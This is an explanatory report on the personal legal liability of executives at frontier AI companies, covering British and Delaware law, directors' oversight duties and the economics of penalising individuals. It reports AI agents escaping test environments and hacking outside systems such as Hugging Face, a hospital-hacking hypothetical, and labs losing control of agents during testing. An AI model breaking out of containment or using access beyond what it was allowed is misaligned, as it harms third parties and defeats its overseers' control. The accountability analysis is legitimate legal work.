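# Personal accountability rules for frontier AI executives across multiple legal systems

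## What does it mean to hold an AI executive personally accountable?

The law treats a company as a person separate from the people who run it. When something goes wrong, the company normally pays the fine or damages, and the people who made the decision pay nothing. Personal liability is the exception, where a legal consequence falls on an individual and not only on the company. Courts have barely begun to apply it to individuals at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The basic concepts are therefore easiest to see in other fields, especially British workplace-safety law, where inspectors and judges have worked with them for decades.

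### The people who take part in a decision

"Executive" has no single legal meaning, and different statutes apply to different people. Suppose a company has a new model ready to sell. In a late test, the model got out of its test environment and into another firm's computers, so the chief security officer writes a memo asking for a delay. The head of product has promised customers a date and argues against it. The chief executive sides with the head of product. The board sees one line about the test in a slide deck and approves the launch. A founder who gave up every formal post years ago, but whom the staff still obey, has been running the launch from home. Some weeks later, while working for a customer, the model breaks into a hospital's records system, and the hospital has to turn patients away.

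The board members are directors, who oversee the company and appoint its chief executive. The chief executive and the chief security officer are officers, appointed to run the company or part of it. A chief executive often sits on the board too, and is then both a director and an officer. The head of product may be neither, but is very probably a senior manager. In British criminal law, that term covers anyone who plays a significant role in making decisions about, or actually managing, the whole or a substantial part of an organisation's activities. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests that it could include regional managers and heads of business divisions. Osborne Clarke stresses that the test is a person's actual influence over decisions, whatever their job title.

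That leaves the founder, a de facto manager who runs the company without holding the post. British company law defines directors broadly. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a director is anyone "occupying the position of director, by whatever name called", and the official notes explain that the wording is loose so that it covers anybody with real power in the company. The Institute of Directors' *De facto directors and their liabilities* points out that nobody can escape a director's liabilities just by failing to register as one. Somebody would still have to prove that the founder was acting as a director and not merely giving advice that people followed.

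Job titles are an unreliable guide to who can be held personally liable. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, gives two examples in its guide for inspectors, *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer*. In *R v Boal*, the appeal judges set aside a bookshop manager's convictions under a fire-safety statute because he only ran the premises from day to day and the provision was "not meant to strike at underlings". In *Armour v Skeen*, prosecutors succeeded against a Scottish council's Director of Roads, although he was not a "director" in the statutory sense. He had failed to write a safety policy as the council had instructed. On that reasoning, this kind of rule is much more likely to reach a head of product than the engineer who switches on a new model.

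### Five routes to an individual

Five kinds of proceeding can reach these people, and one bad release can set off several at once.

The company can sue its directors for breach of duty. *Directors and their general duties* (Lewis Silkin, 2021) explains that directors must put the company's interests before their own. If the hospital affair causes the company large losses, a new board or a liquidator can try to recover them from the directors who approved the launch. Shareholders can also try to do so by suing on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. The most relevant duty here is the oversight duty, which concerns reporting on serious risks and acting on warnings. A director who loses must pay the company out of personal funds, but the hospital receives none of that money.

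Regulators can fine individuals where a statute allows it, as British financial regulators do with bankers. The person loses money and usually some reputation too, because regulators tend to publish their decisions. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has given her opinion that law enforcers "already have authority to charge companies and their CEOs" over dangerous or unvetted products, according to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express.

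American authorities often have to ask a court for civil penalties, as Florida has done. On 1 June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he described the suit as the first of its kind by a state. He wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and a finding that Altman is personally liable, according to The New Indian Express' *'Utter disregard for the risk to human life'*. Although a public authority brought the case, it combines counts for deceptive trade practices with negligence and product liability, the claims that an injured person would make.

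Disqualification bars a person from their current job and from similar jobs at other companies. In Britain, a court can disqualify someone when it convicts them of a sufficiently serious offence connected with the management of a company. A magistrates' court can impose up to five years, and the Crown Court, the higher criminal court, up to fifteen. During that time, the person needs a court's permission to be a director or to take part "directly or indirectly" in forming or managing a company. The ban on indirect participation is meant to cover people like the founder in the example.

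The hospital, or one of its patients, can also sue for damages. Holding a senior post is not normally enough to make an executive liable. The claimant has to show that the executive personally took part in the wrong, so a memo with the chief executive's initials on it would be important evidence. An executive who loses owes the damages personally. Families have already sued OpenAI and the chatbot company Character AI over the suicides of teenagers. Claimants mostly want to sue the company because it has far more money than anyone who works for it.

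The last form of accountability is prosecution, which can end in a fine, a criminal record or prison. Usually only the state or a body with prosecuting powers brings one. The Health and Safety Executive can prosecute a manager alongside the company, even where the company has a single director, because the two are separate in law. It can also prosecute the manager alone, but it must still prove that the company committed an offence. Sentences can be light. After a toddler died at a nursery, a court found that the manager's neglect was to blame and fined her £2,000, according to British Safety Council's *Directors in the dock*. By contrast, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026 would allow up to 20 years in prison for individuals who breach its bans on advanced AI.

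### How much fault the law requires

In most of these proceedings, the parties will argue about the executive's own conduct and state of mind. The hypothetical chief executive can illustrate every level of fault, with small changes to the facts for each one.

Under strict liability, the executive is liable if the model broke into the hospital and she holds the post to which the rule applies, regardless of her state of mind or how careful she was. Legislators impose strict liability on companies much more readily than on people, and even then they often soften it. Several British offences of "failure to prevent" fraud, bribery or tax evasion are strict, but a company is not liable if it can show that it had proper procedures in place.

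Negligence requires that she failed to take the care that a competent person in her position would have taken. She may be negligent without having read the memo if a competent chief executive would have asked for the test results. The harm must also have been foreseeable, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the New York Times that this could be hard to establish when a model behaves harmfully for the first time. Even foreseeable harm does not always amount to negligence. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has considered a robot that injures a child despite extensive precautions. Huq's *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* summarises the Commission's view that the developer may not be negligent, even if the injury was foreseeable, provided that it took all reasonable precautions.

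She is reckless if she knew of the risk and took it without good reason. She would be reckless, for example, if she read the memo, understood that the same thing could happen in a customer's hands, and shipped on the promised date anyway. Florida alleges something close to this about Altman. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, in International Business Times Australia, quotes the state's accusation of "reckless and willful conduct". Uthmeier claims that Altman overruled safety staff even though the company's own documents had warned of the dangers since at least 2023. No court has tested those claims yet, and OpenAI has denied responsibility for the two Florida attacks that the state links to ChatGPT.

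Knowledge requires that she be aware of the facts and not just the risk. Suppose an engineer has told her that the model is now inside the hospital's system, and she leaves it running. Few real cases are likely to be this clear. In another of the Law Commission's examples, an AI system makes false statements to investors without any employee knowing. If a prosecutor cannot show knowledge or recklessness, there may be no crime. Some offences also require intent, which Calo expects to be difficult to prove against an AI company. He said, "You have the possibility of victims without perpetrators."

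British statutes often use the formula "consent, connivance or neglect" to cover a range of fault. The best-known version is in section 37 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. When a company commits a safety offence, a director, manager, secretary or "other similar officer" is also guilty if the offence was committed with their consent or connivance, or is attributable to their neglect. The same applies to anyone who purports to hold such a post. The section covers workplace safety, not software releases, but Parliament could attach the same words to a new offence of launching an unsafe model.

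The chief executive consents if she knows the material facts and agrees to go ahead, even if she has no idea the launch is illegal. She connives if the head of product ships without asking her and she finds out but decides to let it pass. A safety inspector's one-line definition of connivance, from Turner in *Dealing with the controlling mind*, requires only awareness, while the regulator's guide also requires a decision based on that knowledge. Neglect is much wider, because it can include facts that she did not know but ought to have known. HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers* notes that courts have held that directors cannot avoid a charge of neglect by arranging the business so as to stay ignorant, so she cannot protect herself by telling staff to keep test reports from her. The regulator has its inspectors consider, among other things, whether the manager had effective control,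 whether there had been earlier warnings, and whether she failed to take obvious steps.

### Attribution works in the opposite direction

Section 37 extends a company's offence to a manager. Attribution is the reverse rule, under which a manager's offence counts as the company's.

If the head of product lied to the hospital about the failed test to win the contract, he is guilty of fraud under the ordinary criminal law. Attributing his crime to the company makes the company guilty as well but adds nothing to his own liability. Until December 2023, a British prosecutor seeking to convict the company would have had to show that its "directing mind and will" had committed the crime. In practice that meant a member of the board, so the company might well have escaped conviction. Parliament then made companies liable for economic crimes committed by any senior manager acting within his actual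 or apparent authority. Since 29 June 2026, under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, the same rule has applied to every kind of offence.

Britain's tougher law on crimes by senior managers increases the liability of their companies, not of the managers themselves. Under section 250, a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had good procedures, and it can be guilty even if it was the victim of its own manager's crime. It is still unclear how far down the hierarchy "senior manager" extends; when Slaughter and May wrote in May 2026, prosecutors had not brought any cases under the 2023 version. The law also does not make a company liable when an AI agent causes harm and no human has committed an offence, because there is then no offence to attribute to the company.

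### The incidents of 2026

Real examples of that last possibility soon followed. In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little or no human direction, got out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. MeriTalk lists similar incidents at other laboratories. In three of them, Anthropic's models entered the real systems of three organisations during tests in outside evaluators' environments. In another, a Meta model hacked another company after an error in the setup of a test. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had got into an Australian government system. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that by November OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more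 than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesman objected that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

These were tests, not releases, so the people in question are those who approved the tests and their safeguards. Lawyers who spoke to the New York Times thought the developer's liability was fairly clear when an agent hacks somebody during the developer's own testing, because no careless customer shares the blame.

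Khan, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the White House adviser David Sacks seldom agree, but all called for liability, though mostly for companies. An Australian official wanted liability traced to the intent of "a person or a company". In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, the economist Baker (2026) argued that the people who manage AI companies should face prosecution and jail. Tsetis (2026), an investor in Anthropic and xAI, made a more limited proposal in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. He would spare executives whose products simply fail and pursue those who release a product despite knowing of a serious risk, ignore their safety teams or hide problems from regulators.

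Tsetis also writes that nothing yet holds the people at the top legally accountable, which overstates the law. Directors' duties and the ordinary law of negligence and fraud already applied to them, and Florida had sued Altman in June, four months earlier. But Florida's suit was about ChatGPT's effect on its users and came before the attack on Hugging Face. In November, California sued two OpenAI entities over that attack, along with "Does 1-100", placeholders for parties the state may identify later. In the same month, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business over the wider run of incidents, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Neither California nor the nonprofits named an executive as a defendant.

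## Why punish a person when the company can be fined?

The standard answer in economics is that fining the company is usually enough. If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will spend money on safety until another dollar of precaution prevents less than a dollar of harm. It will use bonuses and dismissals to make its staff equally careful. Its prices will also cover the cost of accidents, so customers will not buy too much of a dangerous product. The argument fails if the company cannot pay for all the harm, or if it cannot discipline the person who makes the decision severely enough to deter them.

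### The limits of a corporate fine

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if he cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens deterrence before any accident happens. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat the prospect of a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one, because he cannot lose more than he has. Likewise, an electricity company with $100m in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely, because it can lose no more than $100m.

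Even a company with plenty of money has to act through people, and the state can punish those people more severely than the company can. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, consider an employer that cannot see how careful its staff are and can only react after an accident. It can dismiss the person responsible, who may soon find another job. It can also sue, but it can recover only the assets it can find. The state can collect more, because someone who faces jail for not paying a fine will borrow from friends and relatives to pay it. The state can also imprison the person once the money runs out.

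In their numerical example, carelessness raises the chance of a $500,000 accident from 1% to 4%. Taking care costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 and prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. The most the employer can do is withhold his pay after an accident, which is not enough to make him careful. At about $32,300, the lowest wage that would persuade a careful person to take the job, he does roughly $1,000 better by being careless. If the state also fines him $100,000 after an accident, the employer has to raise the wage to about $33,300 to cover the risk. He can then expect $30,000 if he is careful, after subtracting the $2,000 cost of care, but only $28,000 if he is careless, so he takes care.

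The employer also gains, because it saves far more in damages than it adds in wages. Its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce that cost by a further $1,000 by deducting the employee's fine from the company's damages. Otherwise the company pays for part of the harm twice, once in damages and again in higher wages, and its product becomes too expensive.

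An employer could also pay people more, so that they have more to lose. In *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, Shavell (1997) imagines a nuclear plant operator who could earn $50,000 elsewhere. His employer might pay him $70,000 because he will then be more careful to avoid losing the job. But the extra $20,000 is a cost to the company and a mere transfer from society's point of view, so the company will tend to raise pay less than would be best for society.

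Raising the company's fine would not help much either. A company that already pays for the whole harm has a strong reason to control its staff, and it can do little more to control them except raise their pay. Shavell also warns that damages above the harm would lead people who are already careful to take wasteful, defensive precautions. The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on a firm can discourage it from monitoring its own people. Their argument is about professional firms, such as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, and may not apply to a company that trains AI models.

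These models fit a chief executive less well than a plant operator. She is richer, and a board can see more of what she does, although a founder who dominates the board may have little to fear from it. In 1993 Polinsky and Shavell thought that company heads were unlikely to own several million dollars, except perhaps at very large companies. That is out of date for the founders of leading AI companies, but they could also cause greater harm.

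### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a frontier AI company can delay a launch to repair a safety problem. The delay would cost $300m and cut the chance that the model causes $100bn of harm from 2% to 0.5%. That 1.5-point reduction is worth $1.5bn to society, five times the cost of the delay. But the company can pay at most $15bn, so the reduction is worth only 1.5% of that, or $225m, to the company. This is less than the delay would cost, so the company launches on time without the repair. Raising the threatened fine from $15bn to $100bn would not change its decision, because it could still pay only $15bn.

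The chief executive personally gains $20m by shipping on time. If she faces a penalty only after a disaster, the repair lowers her chance of paying it by 1.5 percentage points, so the penalty would have to exceed $1.3bn ($20m divided by 0.015) for her to prefer waiting. If the law instead required the repair, and a regulator caught half of the executives who skipped it, whether or not anything went wrong, a $40m penalty would cancel her gain. The difference is so large because disasters are rare, and an executive who skips the repair will go unpunished 98 times out of 100 if the authorities wait for the harm.

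The example assumes that everybody knows the probabilities, cares only about average gains and losses, and has no insurance. Liability for the disaster is strict, so the company and the executive would pay even if they had made the repair. Under a fault rule, they could escape liability by making it. Waiting would then be worth $300m to the company, exactly what the delay costs, and the penalty on the executive would have to exceed $1bn. Shavell (1986) also shows, in general terms, that a shortage of assets weakens deterrence less under a fault rule than under strict liability.

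The example also leaves out any loss the executive suffers if the company collapses. A founder usually owns a lot of shares, but even if a disaster made $500m of them worthless, the extra 1.5% risk would cost her $7.5m on average, which is still less than the $20m she gains.

The result is most sensitive to the $15bn. A company with more than $20bn to lose would choose this delay on its own, and the largest technology groups have far more to lose. But they may also face more expensive choices. A delay costing $1.4bn would still be worthwhile for society, but only a company with more than about $93bn at stake would accept it.

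The executive's $20m may also be too low. Tsetis complains that AI leaders personally stand to make billions from decisions that could endanger everybody else. If the executive gained $1bn by shipping on time, even the penalty for skipping the repair would have to reach $2bn. A ban from running companies, or prison, then looks more realistic than a fine. Polinsky and Shavell would likewise use prison once fines can go no higher, preferably only against people at fault, because the threat may then work without the state having to imprison many people.

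### Punishing the decision before the disaster

The example shows that legislators can act before a catastrophe. They can make it an offence to launch a model without a required test, or to hide a failed test, even if the model never hurts anybody.

Dean Baker's comparison with drunk driving supports punishing dangerous conduct before it causes harm, since the police arrest drunk drivers who have not hit anyone. The rest of his argument supports this less well. He does say in Common Dreams that companies that test without proper safeguards should be prepared to face the consequences, but he spends more time on what should happen after a disaster, such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic lights, falsifying the results of a drug trial or scrambling a bank's records. He wants the companies to be fully liable for such harm, and their leaders to know that they could spend much of the rest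 of their lives in prison.

Baker calls criminal liability the "simplest route". He would welcome sensible regulation but does not trust the Trump administration to provide it, and he places more hope in state prosecutors and civil suits. But drunk driving is easy to prosecute because legislators have set a blood alcohol limit and the police can measure it, and AI has no agreed equivalent. Somebody would have to decide which tests a model must pass before launch and then check whether companies had run them, which is most of what a regulator does. Weak checking would also require larger penalties. If the regulator in the example caught one executive in ten instead of one in two, the penalty would have to rise from $40m to $200m.

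Tsetis, who cofounded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol, says that being legally responsible for the safety of its products kept him awake at night, which he considers a good thing. He argues that a checklist covers only what to test, while personal exposure makes a company's leader worry about whatever the list omits. This is a fair objection to relying on specific rules alone, since no regulator can foresee every dangerous shortcut, and it suggests that lawmakers should also keep a general duty to take reasonable steps. But his evidence is his own recollection of a very different product, and he is an investor who believes that accountability would help AI companies by winning them public trust. He takes no position on whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

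### Excessive caution and convenient culprits

Polinsky and Shavell see mistakes by courts and regulators as a reason to be wary of punishing individuals. People who fear a wrong verdict may take far too much care or give up worthwhile projects, especially if they dislike risk. An executive has added reason for caution because the company collects most of the profit from a good launch, but the executive alone would serve the prison sentence.

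Mistakes also weaken deterrence. Suppose the regulator in the worked example still catches half of the executives who skip the repair, but wrongly punishes a tenth of those who make it. Being careful now lowers an executive's risk of punishment by only 40 percentage points, so the penalty has to rise from $40m to $50m. A careful executive then faces an average loss of $5m despite doing nothing wrong. She will want higher pay or insurance to cover it, or another job.

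Polinsky and Shavell address part of this problem by treating the company and its staff differently. They argue that the company should pay for the harm regardless of fault, so that its prices reflect the danger, while the state should punish employees only if they were careless. Tsetis focuses on known risks and would punish fewer people still. Both approaches protect a careful executive only to the extent that she can predict what a court will accept as careful. A rule that requires a particular test is much safer for her than one that requires her to be reasonable.

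It is also often unclear whom to punish. In the hospital example, everyone from the head of product to the board can blame somebody else after the disaster, and the company may be happy to offer up the head of product. Polinsky and Shavell recognise that the difficulty of establishing blame within a team weakens an employer's own discipline. A prosecutor has the same problem and knows less about the company. If four people each gained $20m from the early launch, and investigators could only ever hold one of them responsible, at random, each would face a one-in-eight chance of punishment, and the penalty would have to be $160m to offset the gain.

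One safeguard against scapegoating is to decide who is responsible before the launch, so that nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. Another is to keep the company liable whether or not any of its staff are punished, so that it gains less by blaming one of them. Leniency for companies that cooperate is harder to judge, because it can produce evidence against the person who made the decision but also rewards a company for finding a convenient culprit.

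### Holding the organisation responsible instead

Some lawyers, including Petrin (2026) in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, expect the search for a guilty executive to become less useful as AI systems take over more decisions. If nobody intended or could have foreseen the harm an AI system causes, there may be no human wrong to attribute to the company, and even a civil claim against it can fail.

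Petrin would therefore give the company its own duty to use AI safely, which it could breach even if no individual had made a mistake. Some American courts already do something similar when they combine what several employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge. Judges in AI cases also tend to focus on the organisation. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave out wrong information, a tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own and held the airline responsible. In the long run, Petrin expects managers' personal fault to play only a marginal role, and he is unsure whether their personal liability will remain relevant at all.

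This is a forecast, and Petrin says that for now individual judgment "still reigns supreme". The forecast also fits some decisions better than others. Perhaps nobody could have predicted how the model would get into the hospital's records, but the chief executive knew about the failed test and chose the date anyway. A duty on the company also doesn't give it more money, and the company in the worked example skips the repair even though it is strictly liable from the start.

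Petrin's position also leaves more room for personal liability than it first appears to. In *Corporate Accountability for AI*, a summary for an Oxford law blog, Petrin predicts that the law will eventually judge managers solely by the systems and safeguards they put in place. That standard still applies to individuals, and a penalty for launching without a required safeguard would fit it well.

Slabe (2026), a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, makes a more immediate proposal in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. He wants a new corporate crime modelled on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only for internal use. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. Nobody would need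 to show what any person knew or intended. Slabe was responding to the attack on Hugging Face, which chose to repair the damage with OpenAI rather than sue. He thought no existing crime squarely fitted what the agents had done.

Nobody can imprison a company, which raises the question of what a conviction would add. According to the teaching materials on Open Casebook, criminal penalties deter a company no better than civil liability could, although criminal procedure has some advantages. Slabe replies that a conviction publicly condemns the conduct, and that a court can order the company to withdraw a model or rebuild its safety programme under supervision. Those consequences could matter in the worked example. When careful companies have a defence, delay costs the company exactly as much as it saves, so a small additional threat would make it wait.

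Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because it would convict careful laboratories along with negligent ones and discourage useful work. He is more sympathetic to strict liability in civil claims, where the aim is to compensate victims. This resembles the division Polinsky and Shavell recommend, except that Slabe would punish the company.

Slabe expects it to affect officers indirectly, through their careers and reputations. That may not worry them much if another laboratory is eager to hire them. But he does not oppose punishing individuals directly. As a policy adviser in Australia, he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences that can send a company's officers to prison for up to 25 years.

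## What do directors' duties require of people who run AI companies?

Directors owe their duties to the company, so in the hospital example those duties would start to matter once the company had lost money through damages, fines or cancelled contracts. The duties vary depending on where the company is incorporated, which for most of the leading American laboratories is Delaware.

### The law of the place of incorporation

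Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the place of incorporation governs relations among a company, its managers and its shareholders, wherever the board meets or the harm occurs. If a Delaware company trains a model in San Francisco and the model hacks a hospital in Sydney, Delaware law still determines whether the directors breached their duties to the company. The rule doesn't cover the hospital's own claim, or a case brought by a regulator or prosecutor.

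Shareholders can sue in another state, but the court there will normally apply the same law. In a federal suit in California, shareholders accuse Alphabet's board of ignoring warnings that the company was unlawfully training AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. Alphabet, Google's parent, is a Delaware company, so the California judge will have to apply Delaware law on directors' duties.

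Anthropic is a Delaware company, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale. So are Meta and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs OpenAI's business. The main exception is xAI, which Elon Musk set up in Nevada in 2023. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A subsidiary can be subject to different law from its parent. For example, Google DeepMind's British company is registered in England, and its directors owe it duties under British law.

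Nevada and Texas protect managers more than Delaware does. In Nevada, a director or officer generally owes damages only for fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Texas gave the directors of listed companies similar protection in 2025, and it also lets those companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of the stock, for bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% minimum would be $30bn of shares. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states have been trying to attract companies by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors. A company that reincorporates in another state can change the law on its directors' duties without moving any employees.

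### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. The board of an ordinary Delaware company must run it for the benefit of its shareholders. Anthropic's board must instead balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

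A public benefit charter gives directors more freedom to give up profit. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press article, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company, Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. With one, the directors in the earlier worked example could spend $300m on delaying a launch with less fear that shareholders would sue them.

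The status does much less to punish directors who refuse to delay. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to the public or to people the company harms. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2m worth if that is less. Directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest will lose only if no sensible person would have approved their decision. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic also has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

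Who chooses the directors may affect their decisions more than their legal duties do. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect and remove a majority of the board, while the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

### How Delaware's oversight duty developed

Delaware's oversight duty began with a settlement in 1996. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250m to resolve claims that included illegal payments to doctors, and its shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent them. The judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that they learn of lawbreaking. Lawyers have since called suits over failed oversight "Caremark claims".

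Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors can breach it by "utterly" failing to set up any system for reporting and control, or by setting one up and then "consciously" failing to monitor it, which includes ignoring its warnings. Both require bad faith, so the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. Even serious carelessness is not enough. The court therefore treated a failure of oversight as a breach of the duty of loyalty, even if the directors had nothing to gain from it.

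For years almost every such claim failed at the outset. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, although this was critical to a company that made only ice cream. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. Petrin thinks that the greater attention to "mission critical" risks since then could help claims about AI where the technology is central to a company's business. At a frontier AI company, keeping control of the models is surely such a risk.

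Boeing's shareholders made the same argument after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 a judge refused to dismiss their claim that the board had no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety. The case then settled for $237.5m, payable to Boeing, and the company agreed to create a board safety committee and appoint directors with relevant expertise.

The McDonald's case of 2023 extended the duty to officers. Shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers, like directors, must set up reporting and act on warnings, mainly within their own area of responsibility. The chief security officer in the hospital example would therefore have had a duty to report the failed test, and she did so in her memo.

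### A board that listens but fails to fix the problem

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its bolts for a repair and never put them back. Shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers. Zurn, the judge in the 2021 case, dismissed the new suit in August 2026 in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026).

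This time the board had plenty of information. It discussed safety at every meeting, and the new safety committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders devoted 95 pages of their complaint to reports the directors received, and argued that nearly all were red flags. Zurn feared that accepting this argument would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty. She held that a red flag must show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and that the need to act must be so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The red flag must also concern the kind of misconduct that later caused the damage. Many of the reports were about ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, and others were unrelated to the missing bolts.

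The shareholders' stronger evidence concerned employees who wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. The board heard about this problem repeatedly, and in 2023 management admitted that its efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". But managers had investigated the causes, introduced mandatory training and simplified the instructions. Zurn considered this a risk that management was actively addressing, so the board did not have to step in. Directors therefore do not necessarily act in bad faith if they receive reports on ineffective remedies for two years and do not intervene.

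Courts have ruled the same way in data-security cases. *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026), by the law firm Frantz Ward, recounts that a court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, even though neither of the two committees responsible for overseeing cybersecurity had reported to the full board before hackers compromised the company's software. A claim did survive against the directors of a drug company who had no committee for compliance with drug regulation and no way of seeing the regulator's warning letters, although violations had accumulated for five years. Frantz Ward also argues that a board is failing at oversight if it has not asked whether its AI suppliers test for attacks like the one on Hugging Face. That might be good advice, but the SolarWinds ruling suggests that a court would require much worse conduct before finding bad faith.

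Deliberately breaking the law is a separate kind of disloyalty, even when it makes the company money. This could become important for companies that answer to several countries. Illumina, an American biotechnology company, completed an acquisition in defiance of an order from the European Commission. Its shareholders sued the directors over a fine of about €432m and the $3.09bn spent on running the acquired business separately until it was sold. They lost in October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026), largely because Europe's highest court had by then ruled that the Commission lacked jurisdiction. The directors had also taken extensive legal advice. A board that knowingly ignored a valid European order to withdraw an AI model would find it much harder to use either argument.

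### Who can sue, and what a charter can excuse

The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders who want to sue without the board's approval must show that at least half of the directors cannot judge the matter impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability. The second Boeing case failed on this point, which also benefited the officers because the decision whether to sue them stayed with a board that the judge considered capable of making it.

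A Delaware company's charter can also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies' charters do. It cannot excuse them for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a court dismissed a suit over a cancelled share offering because the shareholder had not alleged facts suggesting bad faith by each director.

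Officers get less protection than directors. Since 2022, a company's charter has been able to shield some officers from paying damages for carelessness when shareholders sue on their own account, but not when the claim belongs to the company. A chief executive can therefore owe the company damages for gross negligence in running a launch, even if the directors who approved it owe nothing.

### The Facebook settlement

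Facebook is the nearest example from a large technology company. In 2012 it agreed with the US Federal Trade Commission to get users' permission before sharing their data. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica later obtained data on millions of users, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5bn fine for violating the 2012 agreement. Shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and other directors in Delaware to make them reimburse the company for fines and legal costs.

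They also accused the board of structuring the $5bn settlement to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. If so, the directors used the company's money to shield its chief executive, which is the opposite of what personal liability is supposed to achieve.

The trial of Meta shareholders' privacy claims opened in July 2025 and ended in a settlement after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to give evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes it as the first case with Caremark claims to reach trial. The court approved the settlement on 7 April 2026 (MLex, *Delaware court approves $190 million Facebook settlement with shareholders*, 2026). All of the $190m goes to Meta and none directly to shareholders (Claims Journal, *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million*, 2025). Meta's board also agreed to change its policies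 on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers (Reuters via KSL, *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*).

The shareholders originally sought at least $7bn, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), or $8bn, according to Reuters. The settlement was less than 3% of either figure, and insurers paid part of it. No judge decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. The case shows that a suit can bring a famous founder within days of testifying, but it is weak evidence that he would have had to pay anything himself.

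### Britain and Australia

British directors owe two duties that bear on product safety. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires them to act in the way they honestly consider most likely to promote the company's success for its shareholders, while having regard to matters such as the long term, employees and the community. This resembles a mild form of public benefit status, but shareholders still come first. Section 174 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. A court asks what a reasonably diligent person in the director's role would have done, and expects more of a director with special expertise. It would therefore expect an AI researcher on the board to understand a failed safety test better than a banker would.

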